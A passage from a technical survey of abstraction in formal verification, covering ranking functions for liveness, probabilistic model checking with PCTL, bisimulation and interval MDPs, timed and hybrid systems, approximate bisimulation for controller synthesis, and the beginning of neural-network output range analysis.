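Tools like Ivy describe systems in first-order logic because automatic solvers handle it well, but many natural ranking functions, such as a sum over all machines in a network of unknown size, cannot be defined in it. In *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic*, Lotan and Shoham (2024) observe that a proof does not need the rank's value, only one formula that guarantees the rank has decreased and another that guarantees it has not increased. These formulas may miss some decreases, since that can make a proof fail but cannot make it wrong.

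Suppose the goal is q and the system satisfies the fairness assumption that r holds infinitely often. A proof that q eventually holds then needs a condition φ with four properties:

1. φ holds initially, unless q does.
2. φ continues to hold after every step until q holds.
3. Under φ, no step before q increases the rank.
4. Under φ, a step taken from a state where r holds decreases the rank, unless it reaches q.

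If q never held, the rank would decrease infinitely often and never increase.

One of their examples is a binary counter that counts down to zero. The number of steps is exponential in the number of digits, and most earlier encodings in first-order logic allow only polynomial ranking functions. But a binary number decreases exactly when some digit changes from 1 to 0 and no more significant digit changes from 0 to 1, and a first-order formula can express that without mentioning the number. Lotan and Shoham used such rankings to verify three protocols by Edsger Dijkstra in which a ring of machines recovers from any faulty state. For two of them, they believe theirs is the first proof that such a solver has checked. Some of their constructions are sound only if the number of machines is finite, though it may be arbitrarily large.

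*Regular Abstractions for Array Systems* (Hong and Lin, 2024) avoids the pigeonhole argument by giving up the finite model. It replaces an array of numbers with a word of the same length, in which each letter records which of a few predicates hold at that position. The alphabet is finite, but the words can have any length, so the model has infinitely many states and need not contain a loop that the system lacks. Tools for systems of words can then check liveness. For Dijkstra's first protocol, Hong and Lin's initial approximation still produced spurious paths, which they removed by choosing better predicates.

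Work on rankings continues with *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026), which combines them with timers.

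## Probabilistic systems and Markov decision processes, 1989–2026

A ranking function rules out an endless loop because it decreases on every round. Chance can also make a loop harmless. Suppose a busy worker finishes at each step with probability ½ and otherwise stays busy. AF done is false because one run stays busy forever. But the probability of still being busy after k steps is (½)ᵏ, so that run has probability 0 and the worker finishes with probability 1. An abstract model of such a system has to preserve probabilities as well as steps.

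### Chains, decision processes and PCTL

A Markov chain is a transition system in which each state s has a probability distribution P(s, ·) over next states. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state has one or more such distributions, usually one per action. Something outside the model chooses a distribution, and the next state is drawn at random from it. The choices may represent an operator's decisions or the unpredictable order in which concurrent processes move.

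A scheduler, also called a policy or an adversary, is a rule for making these choices. Given the run so far, it selects one of the available distributions or a random mixture of them. An MDP with a fixed scheduler behaves like a Markov chain, so an event such as "the worker eventually crashes" has a definite probability. Across all schedulers, the event has a minimum and a maximum probability.

The logic PCTL, which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced for Markov chains, replaces the quantifiers A and E of CTL with a probability operator. The formula P≥q(ψ) holds in a state if ψ has probability at least q under every scheduler, and P≤q, P<q and P>q are defined similarly. The path formula ψ is X f, f U g or the bounded until f U≤ⁿ g, which requires g to hold within n steps. So P≤0.01(F crashed) puts an upper bound on the maximum probability of a crash, and P≥0.99(F done) puts a lower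 bound on the minimum probability of finishing. Negation expresses that some scheduler meets a bound. For example, ¬P<0.99(F done) means that at least one scheduler finishes with probability 0.99 or more.

Value iteration computes these extremes. Start with the value 1 in every target state and 0 elsewhere, and in each round replace the value of every other state s by

xₙ₊₁(s) = max over the distributions μ available at s of Σₜ μ(t)·xₙ(t).

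After n rounds, xₙ(s) is the maximum probability of reaching the target within n steps, and it rises towards the maximum probability of ever reaching it. Taking the minimum over μ instead gives the minimum probability. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) notes that tools commonly stop when the values change by less than some threshold. The result can be far from the true probability. If a state moves to the target with probability 10⁻⁷ per step and otherwise stays where it is, the first round changes its value only from 0 to 10⁻⁷, which may be below the threshold, although the true value is 1. Interval iteration avoids the problem by computing an upper bound as well as a lower one, and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adapts it to models whose probabilities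 are uncertain.

### Bisimulation on Markov chains

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou defined probabilistic bisimulation in 1989 and published the full version in 1991. On a Markov chain, it is an equivalence relation R such that whenever (s, s′) is in R,

1. L(s) = L(s′);
2. for every class C of R, s and s′ have the same probability of moving into C.

The second clause compares the probabilities of moving into whole classes because the probabilities of individual transitions need not match. Suppose one busy state moves to done with probability 0.9, another moves to two copies of done with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and both crash with the remaining probability 0.1. If done and its copies are bisimilar, the two busy states are too.

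Partition refinement still computes the coarsest such relation on a finite chain, but it now splits a block whenever two of its members have different probabilities of moving into some block.

Two states of a Markov chain are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same PCTL formulas. Bisimilar states also satisfy the same formulas of PCTL*, which extends PCTL to arbitrary path formulas.

Two systems can have equal trace probabilities without being bisimilar. For example, one worker without stops draws a job of length n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, counts down and is then done. Another, also without stops, has probability ½ of finishing at each step. Both are busy for exactly n steps with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so their traces have the same distribution. But the counting worker is certain to be done next when it reaches busy(1), while the other worker, whenever it is busy, has probability ½ of staying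 busy. The formula P>0(F(busy ∧ P≥1(X done))) is therefore true only of the counting worker.

### Simulation between decision processes

In 1994 and 1995, Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch extended simulation and bisimulation to systems with both nondeterministic choice and probability. In their definition, a distribution μ over the states of M matches a distribution ν over the states of A if the probability μ(t) of each state t can be split among states of A that the relation H pairs with t, so that each state b of A receives exactly ν(b) in total. H is a probabilistic simulation if, whenever it relates s to a, the two states have equal labels and every distribution available at s matches one available at a or a mixture of those available at a. Initial states must be related as before.

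This relation allows one to carry a scheduler from M over to A. Run M under some scheduler and, at each step, use the splitting of μ to pick a related state of A. The resulting run of A always has the same labels as the run of M. Its next state follows a mixture of the distributions that A offers, so some scheduler of A produces it. Every scheduler of M thus has a counterpart in A with the same trace probabilities. For any event G that depends only on the trace, it follows that

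min_A(G) ≤ min_M(G) ≤ max_M(G) ≤ max_A(G).

The abstract maximum is at least the concrete maximum, and the abstract minimum is at most the concrete minimum. Both inequalities can be strict. Suppose a worker receives a routine job or a hard job with probability ½ each. Routine jobs crash with probability 0.1 and hard ones with 0.3, so a job crashes with probability 0.2. The abstract model merges the two kinds of job into one busy state with a choice between the two distributions.

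| | Minimum probability of a crash | Maximum probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Abstract model | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The check on the model correctly shows that the worker crashes with probability at most 0.3 under every scheduler. In the model, some scheduler also keeps that probability down to 0.1, but no scheduler of the worker can, because chance decides which job arrives. As with A and E, only claims about every scheduler transfer from the model to the worker.

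### PCTL cannot see every choice

Bisimilar states of an MDP satisfy the same PCTL formulas, but the converse fails. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three differently labelled end states. State s offers the transitions in the first two rows of the following table, and state r offers those in all three.

| Distribution | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
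|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| right | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| middle | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No mixture of left and right gives the middle row, because getting 0.4 for s₁ requires mixing them equally, which gives 0.35 for s₂. So s and r are not bisimilar. But for every set of end states, the middle row's probability lies between those of the other two, so the middle row never changes the minimum or maximum. PCTL compares only these extremes with thresholds, so it cannot distinguish s from r.

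PCTL* can separate more states than PCTL. No PCTL* formula separates s and r in the original example, but Song and colleagues extend it so that s₁ stays put with probability 0.6, s₃ does so with probability 0.5, and all other moves lead to a fourth state. The probability of being in s₁ or s₃ for two steps in a row is then 0.38 under left, 0.35 under right and 0.39 under middle. A PCTL* formula with the threshold 0.38 is therefore true of s and false of r, while PCTL still cannot distinguish them. CTL and CTL* separate the same states on ordinary transition systems, but their probabilistic counterparts do not always do so when a system combines probability with nondeterministic choice. Segala had asked for a relation that matches the logic exactly, and Song and colleagues define one for PCTL and another for PCTL*.

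### Interval models

When states with different transition probabilities are merged, the resulting abstract state has many distributions. An interval MDP summarises them by giving each transition a lower and an upper bound. Interval MDPs originated in the 1990s, when Thomas Dean, Robert Givan and Sonia Leach merged states whose transition probabilities were close but not necessarily equal. The bounds can also come from samples of an unknown system.

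Suppose the worker crashes with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 per step in each of the merged busy states. If it stays busy until it crashes, the chance of a crash within ten steps is between 1 − 0.99¹⁰ and 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or between 9.6% and 26.3%.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe an interval MDP as a game between an agent, who chooses actions, and an opponent called nature, who chooses probabilities within the intervals. Robust value iteration computes the best result the agent can guarantee. For the probability of reaching a target, each round computes

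V(s) = max over actions a of min over the permitted distributions μ of Σₜ μ(t)·V(t).

A simple procedure computes the inner minimum. It gives every successor its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability in order of increasing value, raising each successor up to its upper bound until no probability is left. For example, if `done` is the goal state, with value 1, and `busy` has a current value of 0.8, then `busy` receives remaining probability before `done` does.

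| Successor | Value | Interval | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| crashed | 0 | [0.01, 0.03] | 0.03 |
| busy | 0.8 | [0.60, 0.75] | 0.75 |
| done | 1 | [0.20, 0.38] | 0.22 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.81. Of the remaining 0.19, crashed gets 0.02, then busy gets 0.15 and done gets the last 0.02. The new value of busy is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.22 = 0.82, and further rounds converge to 0.88. The worker therefore finishes with probability at least 0.88 for any transition probabilities within the bounds.

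Nature may choose a different distribution on each visit. This suits merged states, since two visits to the same merged state may involve different original states. Suilen and colleagues also discuss a stricter reading, in which nature chooses once and keeps that distribution for every visit. For interval MDPs, both readings give the same optimal worst-case value when the objective has no deadline.

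Intervals lose some information. If a merged state contains the left and right distributions of Song's example, its intervals are [0.3, 0.5], [0.3, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.4]. These intervals also allow the middle distribution, which is not the distribution of any member state or a mixture of those distributions. The bounds remain sound, but they can be wider than those from an abstraction that keeps the original distributions.

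A lower bound of 0 on a transition probability can reduce a guaranteed probability from 1 to 0. If the worker leaves busy with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 at each step, it eventually leaves with probability 1. If the interval is [0, 0.03], nature can choose 0 at every step, and the guaranteed probability of ever leaving is 0. This is the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious loop, and it occurs when all the job lengths of the worker from the earlier sections are merged. The interval for leaving busy is then [0, 1], because busy(1) always leaves in one step and busy(7) never does. The guaranteed probability of P2 is therefore 0 in the model, although the worker satisfies P2 on every run.

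Definitions of interval MDPs often exclude this case. Suilen and colleagues require each transition either to be impossible or to have a positive lower bound, so the graph of possible steps is the same whichever probabilities nature chooses. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) has the same restriction. An engineer who replaces a 0 by 0.0001 to satisfy the definition is claiming that the transition always has at least that probability. If the claim is false, the check can report a guaranteed probability of 1 when the true value is 0. Requirements with a deadline are much less sensitive to this change. With a lower bound of 0.0001, the guaranteed probability of leaving within 100 steps is about 1%, and it falls smoothly to 0 as the bound does.

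Michael Huth, and later Harald Fecher and colleagues, defined a three-valued semantics for PCTL on interval Markov chains. If a formula is true or false on the interval model, it has the same value on the concrete chain that the model abstracts.

### Keeping two kinds of choice apart

An abstract MDP contains both the choices of the original system and new ones that come from merging states, and simulation does not distinguish between them. In *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006) observe that the resulting single pair of bounds on an event's probability can be useless. If the event's minimum probability is close to 0 and its maximum is close to 1, the bounds will also be close to 0 and 1, however precise the abstraction is.

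They therefore turn the abstract model into a game with two players. In a merged state,

1. player 1 picks a member of the merged state;
2. player 2 picks one of the distributions available to that member;
3. chance picks the next merged state.

Player 1 represents the uncertainty introduced by merging states, and player 2 represents the system's own choices. Members of a merged state that have the same distributions over merged states count as one option for player 1, so the game can be much smaller than the system.

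For instance, let a merged busy state have two members, and let an operator run each job carefully or fast. One member crashes with probability 0.1 when run carefully and 0.6 when run fast. The other crashes with probability 0.2 or 0.8. Treating all choices alike gives the bounds 0.1 and 0.8 for both the minimum and the maximum. The game gives four:

| Bound on the probability of a crash | Player 1 | Player 2 | Value |
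|---|---|---|---|
| minimum, from below | minimises | minimises | 0.1 |
| minimum, from above | maximises | minimises | 0.2 |
| maximum, from below | minimises | maximises | 0.6 |
| maximum, from above | maximises | maximises | 0.8 |

The new value, 0.2, shows that whichever member the worker is in, the operator has a scheduler that keeps the risk at 20% or less. A must step into a set has the same effect for EX, because each member can use a different step.

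The gap between the bounds on one quantity also shows how much precision merging states loses, whereas in a single pair of bounds that loss is mixed with the real difference between good and bad schedulers. If the gap is too wide, a tool can split merged states and try again. Kwiatkowska and colleagues left the choice of partition to the user. They tested the method on Zeroconf, a protocol that lets devices choose their own network addresses, and reported a significant reduction in model size. Kattenbelt and colleagues added two automatic refinement methods, but their prototype still had to build the full MDP before reducing it. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a tool that extracts the game directly from the model's description, so it can also handle infinite systems.

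These bounds concern reaching a set of states. In *Abstraction Framework for Markov Decision Processes and PCTL via Games*, Kattenbelt and Huth set out what an abstraction needs to be sound for arbitrary PCTL formulas. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still uses the original construction, adding action labels to the game so that one can generate policies from it, and relies on the 2006 theorem for its bounds.

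### Distances instead of equivalence

Probabilistic bisimulation requires exactly equal probabilities. Two states that crash with probabilities 0.01 and 0.0100001 are not bisimilar, although the difference has no practical importance. Most probabilities in a model are estimates, and a small change in one estimate can make bisimilar states no longer bisimilar and so enlarge the quotient.

In 1999 Josée Desharnais, Vineet Gupta, Radha Jagadeesan and Prakash Panangaden replaced the yes-or-no relation of bisimilarity with a distance between states that is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004), Ferns, Panangaden and Precup adapted the idea to MDPs with rewards. In their setting, taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps in the future is weighted by γᵗ, for a discount factor γ < 1. The value V*(s)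 is the greatest expected discounted total reward that a policy can earn from s.

Their distance d is the smallest solution of

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [(1 − γ)·|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ·K(P(s, a), P(s′, a))].

Here P(s, a) is the distribution over next states, and K is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest total of m·d(t, t′) over all ways of turning one distribution into the other by moving amounts m of probability from states t to states t′. The distance is therefore small when the distributions differ only slightly in their probabilities, or when they lead to different but similar states.

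**Theorem.** |V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) / (1 − γ).

The proof is by induction over the rounds of value iteration. If the values of any two next states differ by no more than the distance between them, then the expected values differ by no more than the transport cost.

The bound can be exact. Suppose a good state earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever and a bad state always earns 0, so that their distance is 1. States s and s′ earn nothing and lead to the good state with probabilities 0.99 and 0.98 respectively, and otherwise to the bad one. With γ = 0.9, the distance between s and s′ is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The theorem then limits the difference in their values to 0.09, which is the actual difference.

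The guarantee is weaker for a merged model because errors accumulate along a run. If every state lies within ε of a chosen centre of its cluster, the cluster's value differs from each member's by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². No value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05 for γ = 0.9, or below 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Ferns and colleagues also prove a tighter bound from the average distances within clusters. On a five-by-five grid, this second bound was much closer to the true error, but it also became looser as γ grew.

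In the same experiment they compared d with a distance based on total variation, which measures how differently two distributions weight the bisimulation classes and ignores how similar those classes are. This distance was between 100 and 10,000 times faster to compute, but for high γ it went abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything. They acknowledge that computing d for all pairs of states is impractical on large models. Their follow-up, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005), showed that the optimal value also varies continuously with the distance when there are infinitely many states.

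Two states can be a small distance apart and still differ greatly in the probability of an event that has no deadline. Suppose one state earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and another does the same except that it crashes with probability 10⁻⁶ per step and then earns nothing. For γ = 0.9 their distance is about 0.000009, but the probability of ever crashing is 0 from the first state and 1 from the second. The distance is small because, with discounting, a crash after a million steps hardly affects the total reward.

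### A guarantee that leaves room to optimise

In control engineering, the designer chooses the policy and needs to know that some policy works in the concrete system. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, obtain this guarantee from an interval MDP by requiring that each abstract action translate into control inputs for the concrete system. One of their examples is a simple car with noisy steering that must reach a goal region and avoid obstacles. They divide its positions and headings into 20 × 20 × 11 cells, which gives 4,400 abstract states, and use 35 abstract actions.

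Earlier methods of this kind assign one input to each abstract action, which leaves no freedom to adjust the input while the system runs. Riccardi and colleagues instead assign each action a small range of steering changes and speeds. The probability interval for moving between two cells runs from the lowest to the highest probability over all points in the starting cell and all inputs in the range.

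The relation behind the method is a probabilistic alternating simulation. Whenever a concrete state x belongs to cell s, every input that the action a permits at x must lead to a distribution over next states that matches one within the intervals of (s, a). For an abstract policy σ and any concrete policy π that always stays within the permitted ranges, it follows that

min over nature of Pr_A(G under σ) ≤ Pr_M(G under π) ≤ max over nature of Pr_A(G under σ).

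So if robust value iteration finds a σ that guarantees the goal with probability 0.9, every such π achieves at least 0.9 on the real dynamics. While the system runs, an optimiser can search the permitted inputs for, say, the one that uses the least energy. The guarantee holds even if the optimiser uses approximate dynamics or sometimes finds no solution, as long as the controller always applies a permitted input.

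Wider ranges leave more room for optimisation, but they also widen the intervals, which lowers the guaranteed probability. In the experiments, costs were lower than with a standard interval abstraction, but the guarantee was also slightly lower. The theorem assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution. If a car meets a long stretch of ice, this assumption fails and the computed probability no longer applies.

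## Continuous systems and approximate simulation, 1994–2026

Riccardi and colleagues divided a car's positions and headings into cells because a physical system has infinitely many states. The bisimulation quotient of such a system is usually infinite too, for the same reason as the worker's. Suppose a drone spirals outwards from a beacon, doubling its distance on every lap, and a fence runs from the beacon to a point 1 km away. A drone that is over the fence 2⁻ⁿ km from the beacon crosses it n + 1 times, counting the present crossing. A formula can count these crossings even without the next operator X, because the label "over the fence" switches on and off at each one. States with different n are therefore not bisimilar, so no finite system is bisimilar to the drone.

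### Clocks and regions

The best-known exception is the timed automaton, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill presented in full in 1994. It is a finite transition system with a finite number of clocks, all running at the same speed. A step can reset clocks to 0 and can have a condition that compares a clock with a whole number, such as x ≤ 3. A state consists of a location in the finite system and the readings of all the clocks, so there are infinitely many states.

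Alur and Dill merged the states that no condition can ever tell apart. For each clock x, let c_x be the largest number with which any condition compares it. Two states with the same location belong to the same region if

1. for every clock x, either both readings exceed c_x or both have the same whole-number part;
2. for every clock that does not exceed c_x, the fractional part is 0 in both states or in neither;
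3. for every two such clocks, the fractional parts come in the same order in both states.

Clause 3 matters because the order determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. Letting time pass from x = 0.3 and y = 0.6 can lead to a state where x < 1 and y ≥ 1, but this is impossible from x = 0.6 and y = 0.3.

If the worker has one clock, which it resets when it takes a job, and the largest constant is 3, each location has eight regions: the clock values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the three open intervals between them, and all values above 3.

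States in the same region are bisimilar if a step is either a step of the automaton or the passing of any amount of time. As time passes, they go through the same regions in the same order and satisfy the same conditions, and they remain equivalent after a reset. The quotient is finite, so an algorithm can check it. It does not record how long each delay lasted, so checking a deadline requires an extra clock. For liveness properties, the check must also exclude runs with infinitely many steps in a finite time, which Alur and Dill did with fairness conditions.

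With k clocks, a location has at most k! · 2ᵏ · ∏(2c_x + 2) regions. For ten clocks with constants up to 10, this bound is about 10²³.

In 2000 Alur, Thomas Henzinger, Gerardo Lafferriere and George Pappas surveyed which hybrid systems have finite quotients. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with jumps between modes. Finite bisimulations still exist if clocks run at different constant rates, provided that a jump resets a clock whenever it changes the clock's rate. Without this condition, no algorithm can decide in general whether the system reaches a given state. Another class with finite bisimulations, the o-minimal systems, allows richer motion, such as exponential growth and decay. It excludes spirals like the drone's, and every jump must set the new continuous state independently of the old one. A car keeps its speed when it changes gear, so it belongs to neither class.

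### Matching up to an error

Girard and Pappas (2007) argued in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* that exact relations are not robust and are too strict for systems that interact with the physical world. In their definition, each state s has an observation o(s), such as a position. A relation R between the states of M and A is an ε-approximate bisimulation if it meets the clauses of a bisimulation, except that for each (s, a) in R the labels need not be equal, but o(s) and o(a) must be at most ε apart. If only the model has to match the system's steps, R is an ε-approximate simulation, and with ε = 0 the relations are exact. The bound ε applies to every pair of states that matching runs pass through, so the error does not add up and the runs stay within ε of each other forever.

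However, the formula has to change before it is checked on the model. If its labels are regions of space and it is in negation normal form, the new formula replaces "in R" with "in R shrunk by ε" and "not in R" with "outside R grown by ε". The shrunk region contains the points whose surroundings up to distance ε lie entirely in R. If the new formula is true of the model, the original is true of the system. This holds for ACTL* under an approximate simulation and for all of CTL* under an approximate bisimulation. Only the label case of the earlier proofs changes: if the model state a lies in the shrunk region, the related system state s is at most ε away and therefore lies in R.

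Suppose a car must always stay at least 1 m from a wall, and the model is accurate to ε = 0.2 m. Checking this requirement unchanged on the model would be unsound, since the model could keep 1.05 m away while the car comes within 0.85 m. The right formula for the model is "always at least 1.2 m away". If the relation is a bisimulation, the model can also reveal that the car violates the requirement.

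| Smallest distance on any run of the model | Conclusion about the car |
|---|---|
| 1.2 m or more | it always keeps 1 m away |
| less than 0.8 m | some run comes closer than 1 m |
| from 0.8 m to just under 1.2 m | none |

Shrinking can also remove a region. If the car must stop with its centre inside a strip 0.3 m wide, shrinking the strip by 0.2 m on each side leaves it empty, so the model cannot be used to prove that the car stops there.

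The model need not be finite. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues designed a control law that keeps a robot with realistic dynamics within a fixed distance of a simpler moving point. They then tightened the specification to allow for this distance and planned the point's motion.

### When a finite approximate model exists

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, proved that such models exist for systems in which the effect of the starting state fades over time. This means that if two runs start at distance r and receive the same input, their distance after time t is at most β(r, t), where β grows with r and falls to 0 as t grows. The model samples the system every τ seconds, rounds its state to a grid of spacing η, and uses a set of inputs that reproduces every reachable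 state to within μ.

**Theorem.** If β(ε, τ) + μ + η/2 ≤ ε, the model and the sampled system are ε-approximately bisimilar.

The proof adds up the errors of one step. Two related states start at most ε apart, and after τ seconds the dynamics have reduced this bound to β(ε, τ). Replacing the input adds at most μ and rounding adds at most η/2, so the new states are again at most ε apart. Suitable values always exist, because τ can be chosen large enough that β(ε, τ) < ε, and μ and η can then be made small enough to keep the total at most ε. If the system's state space is bounded, the model is finite.

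Suppose the car steers towards a target distance u from the wall, so that its current distance y follows dy/dt = u − y. After time t, the gap between two such cars with the same target has shrunk by a factor of e⁻ᵗ. For ε = 0.2, τ = 1, μ = 0.02 and η = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.074 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.194, which is less than ε, so the condition holds. Between 0 and 10 m, the grid has 51 points, and 201 targets spaced 5 cm apart are enough.

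If the car starts at 5 m and its targets are never below 1.5 m, the model never goes below 1.4 m, which proves the requirement. If targets go down to exactly 1 m, the model reaches 1.0 m and the check is inconclusive. The real car approaches 1 m without crossing it, but it has no margin, and the check remains inconclusive on a finer grid.

Some stability is necessary for a bisimulation. Pola and Girard's paper gives the example dx/dt = x, in which the gap between any two runs grows exponentially. A model with countably many states must pair some state with two different numbers. Since the system must match the model's steps, the runs from both numbers must stay within ε of the same run of the model, which is impossible once they are more than 2ε apart. A one-way simulation can still exist, because the model can include extra steps to cover the growing gap.

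Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, let the permitted error depend on the state. Their example, dx/dt = x sampled every ln 2 seconds, doubles a number at every step. On the numbers from 1 to 16, a uniform error of 0.5 requires 32 abstract states. If the error may grow from 0.5 at 1 to 3 at 13, eight states are enough. On all numbers from 1 upwards, no uniform error works, but an error of one third of the abstract value does. The abstraction then has one state for each interval from 2ⁱ to 2ⁱ⁺¹, so it still has infinitely many states.

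For deterministic systems without inputs, models of this kind have been proved to exist even if runs never converge, as long as the distance between runs stays within a bound set by their initial distance. The accompanying algorithm produced models up to 50% smaller than grids built by the older method. A model of a car could keep the error small near the wall and let it grow elsewhere.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 51 values for each variable, four variables give 6.8 million points and six give 17.6 billion. Halving the grid spacing for six variables multiplies the number of points by about 64. One remedy is to build a model of each part of the system and combine them. Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* for the temperatures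 in a building with random disturbances. They modeled up to fourteen rooms this way, while computing a single model for the whole building failed beyond ten.

### Using a controller found on the model

Engineers often want the model to supply a controller as well as a proof, and plain simulation does not guarantee a usable controller. It ensures that the model has every step of the system, but a controller also needs the steps it chooses in the model to exist in the system. In the worker's four-state model, for example, an operator can stop a job by choosing the step from busy to stopped, but the real worker has no such step in busy(7).

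Disturbances, on the other hand, must carry over from the system to the model. In 1998 Alur, Henzinger, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi combined both requirements in alternating simulation, which they defined for systems of several agents. For a controlled system, each input may lead to several next states, depending on the disturbance. A relation H is an alternating simulation if, whenever (s, a) is in H, the labels agree and

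for every input u available at a, there is an input v available at s such that every state t to which v can lead from s forms a pair in H with some state b to which u can lead from a.

If a controller enforces an LTL formula on the model, one can then control the system as follows, starting from a related pair (s, a):

1. Let the model's controller choose an input u at a.
2. Apply the matching input v to the system.
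3. Observe the new state t, choose a related state b that u can reach from a, and continue from (t, b).

Every run of the system now follows a run of the controlled model with the same labels, so it satisfies the formula. The probabilistic relation of Riccardi and colleagues has the same structure, with distributions in place of next states.

When there are no disturbances, each input leads to one outcome, and the two-way matching of a bisimulation is enough. Pola and colleagues used this to control a pendulum, with a model that had 25 states and an error of 0.25. The controller made the pendulum alternate between two periodic motions. The guarantee is coarse, because one motion swings between the angles −0.4 and 0, and −0.2 is within the error of both angles. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) extended the existence result to systems with disturbances, using an approximate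 alternating bisimulation.

The two-way relation also makes a failed search for a controller informative about the system. Under a one-way relation, as Saharsh and colleagues note, the system may have a controller even if the model has none.

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, found two practical problems with alternating simulation. One is that the controller may need to know the exact state of the system. Suppose a car is left of, right of, or on the centre line, and the model merges left and right into "off centre", with a single input that leads back to the centre. The relation between the car and the model is an alternating simulation, since the car can steer right from the left and left from the right. But if a sensor reports only "off centre", the controller cannot determine which way to steer.

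The other problem is that step 3 requires the controller to contain the whole model to keep track of b. Such models can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

A feedback refinement relation Q avoids both. It pairs every state of the system with at least one abstract state, and whenever (s, a) is in Q,

1. every input available at a is also available at s;
2. if such an input u can lead from s to t, then it can lead from a to every abstract state that Q pairs with t.

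The controller now only has to read the current cell and apply the input that the model's controller chooses there. In the centre-line example, the model must allow steering left from "off centre" to lead either to the centre or further off, so a controller designed on the model can no longer rely on a correction that the sensor cannot support. Reissig and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if this simple connection is sound for every controller of the model, then Q must be a feedback refinement relation. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) uses the version in which every state belongs to exactly one cell.

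Measurement errors require overlapping cells. If a sensor may be off by 5 cm, a car near a border can appear in either of two cells, so Q must pair it with both, and the controller must succeed whichever cell the sensor reports. Treating the error as a random jump of the car itself is unsound. In a counterexample by Reissig and colleagues, a sensor confuses two states, b and c. The controller works if the system really jumps between them, but the system may instead stay in c while the sensor reports b every time. The controller then keeps applying the input meant for b and never reaches the goal.

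### Between two samples

All these guarantees for sampled systems cover only the sampling instants. The pendulum's error bound holds every two seconds, and the theorem gives no bound in between. The car with the target distance moves straight towards its target, so between two samples it is never closer to the wall than at the nearer of the two. A car that swerves could be 1.3 m from the wall at both samples and 0.9 m from it halfway between them.

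For a requirement to avoid a region, a larger margin is enough to cover the time between samples. If the car's distance from the wall changes by at most v metres per second, a car that is at least D away at two successive samples, τ seconds apart, is at least D − vτ/2 away in between, because it must be back at D by the second sample. With v = 0.5 and τ = 1, this adds 0.25 m to the margin. Together with ε = 0.2, the model must stay 1.45 m from the wall. Reissig and colleagues build such margins into the specification before they search for a controller.

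Margins do not recover the order of events between samples. If a car enters a charging area and leaves a road between two samples, the samples do not show which happened first, and the truth of an "until" formula may depend on the order. In *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems*, Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025) therefore record one of four patterns for each label over each interval: true throughout, true only up to some moment, true only after some moment, or never true. They translate LTL formulas without X into automata that read these patterns, and their method does not require the system to be stable.

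Four patterns are enough only if, during one interval, a run never crosses the borders of two different regions and never crosses the same border twice. A short enough interval guarantees the first condition. If borders are at least 2 m apart and the car's speed is at most 0.5 m/s, any τ below 4 seconds will do. Shortening the interval does not guarantee the second condition, because a car can clip the edge of a forbidden region and leave again within an arbitrarily short time. Pruekprasert and Eberhart suggest ruling this out with a barrier function, a quantity that keeps falling once the car has crossed the border and so prevents it from returning within the interval.

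## Finite models of neural networks, controllers and policies, 2019–2026

The methods in the last section build a finite model first and then search it for a controller. With machine learning, training produces a neural network that steers the car, and anyone who wants a guarantee has to build a finite model afterwards.

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function, usually ReLU, R(z) = max(0, z). The weights are known after training, so a tool can derive a sound model from them, much as Clarke and colleagues derived one from program text.

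The basic question about a network is whether any input in a given region produces an output above a threshold. This problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and the difficulty grows quickly with the number of neurons. Researchers therefore tried merging neurons, as others had merged states.

### Intervals on the weights

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge neurons of the same layer and put an interval on each edge between merged neurons. An interval that runs only from the smallest to the largest of the original weights would be unsound. Suppose an input feeds two hidden neurons, both feed the output, and every weight is 1. For the input 1, the output is 2. Merging the hidden neurons and keeping the weights at 1 gives an output of 1, because the output now receives one hidden value instead of two.

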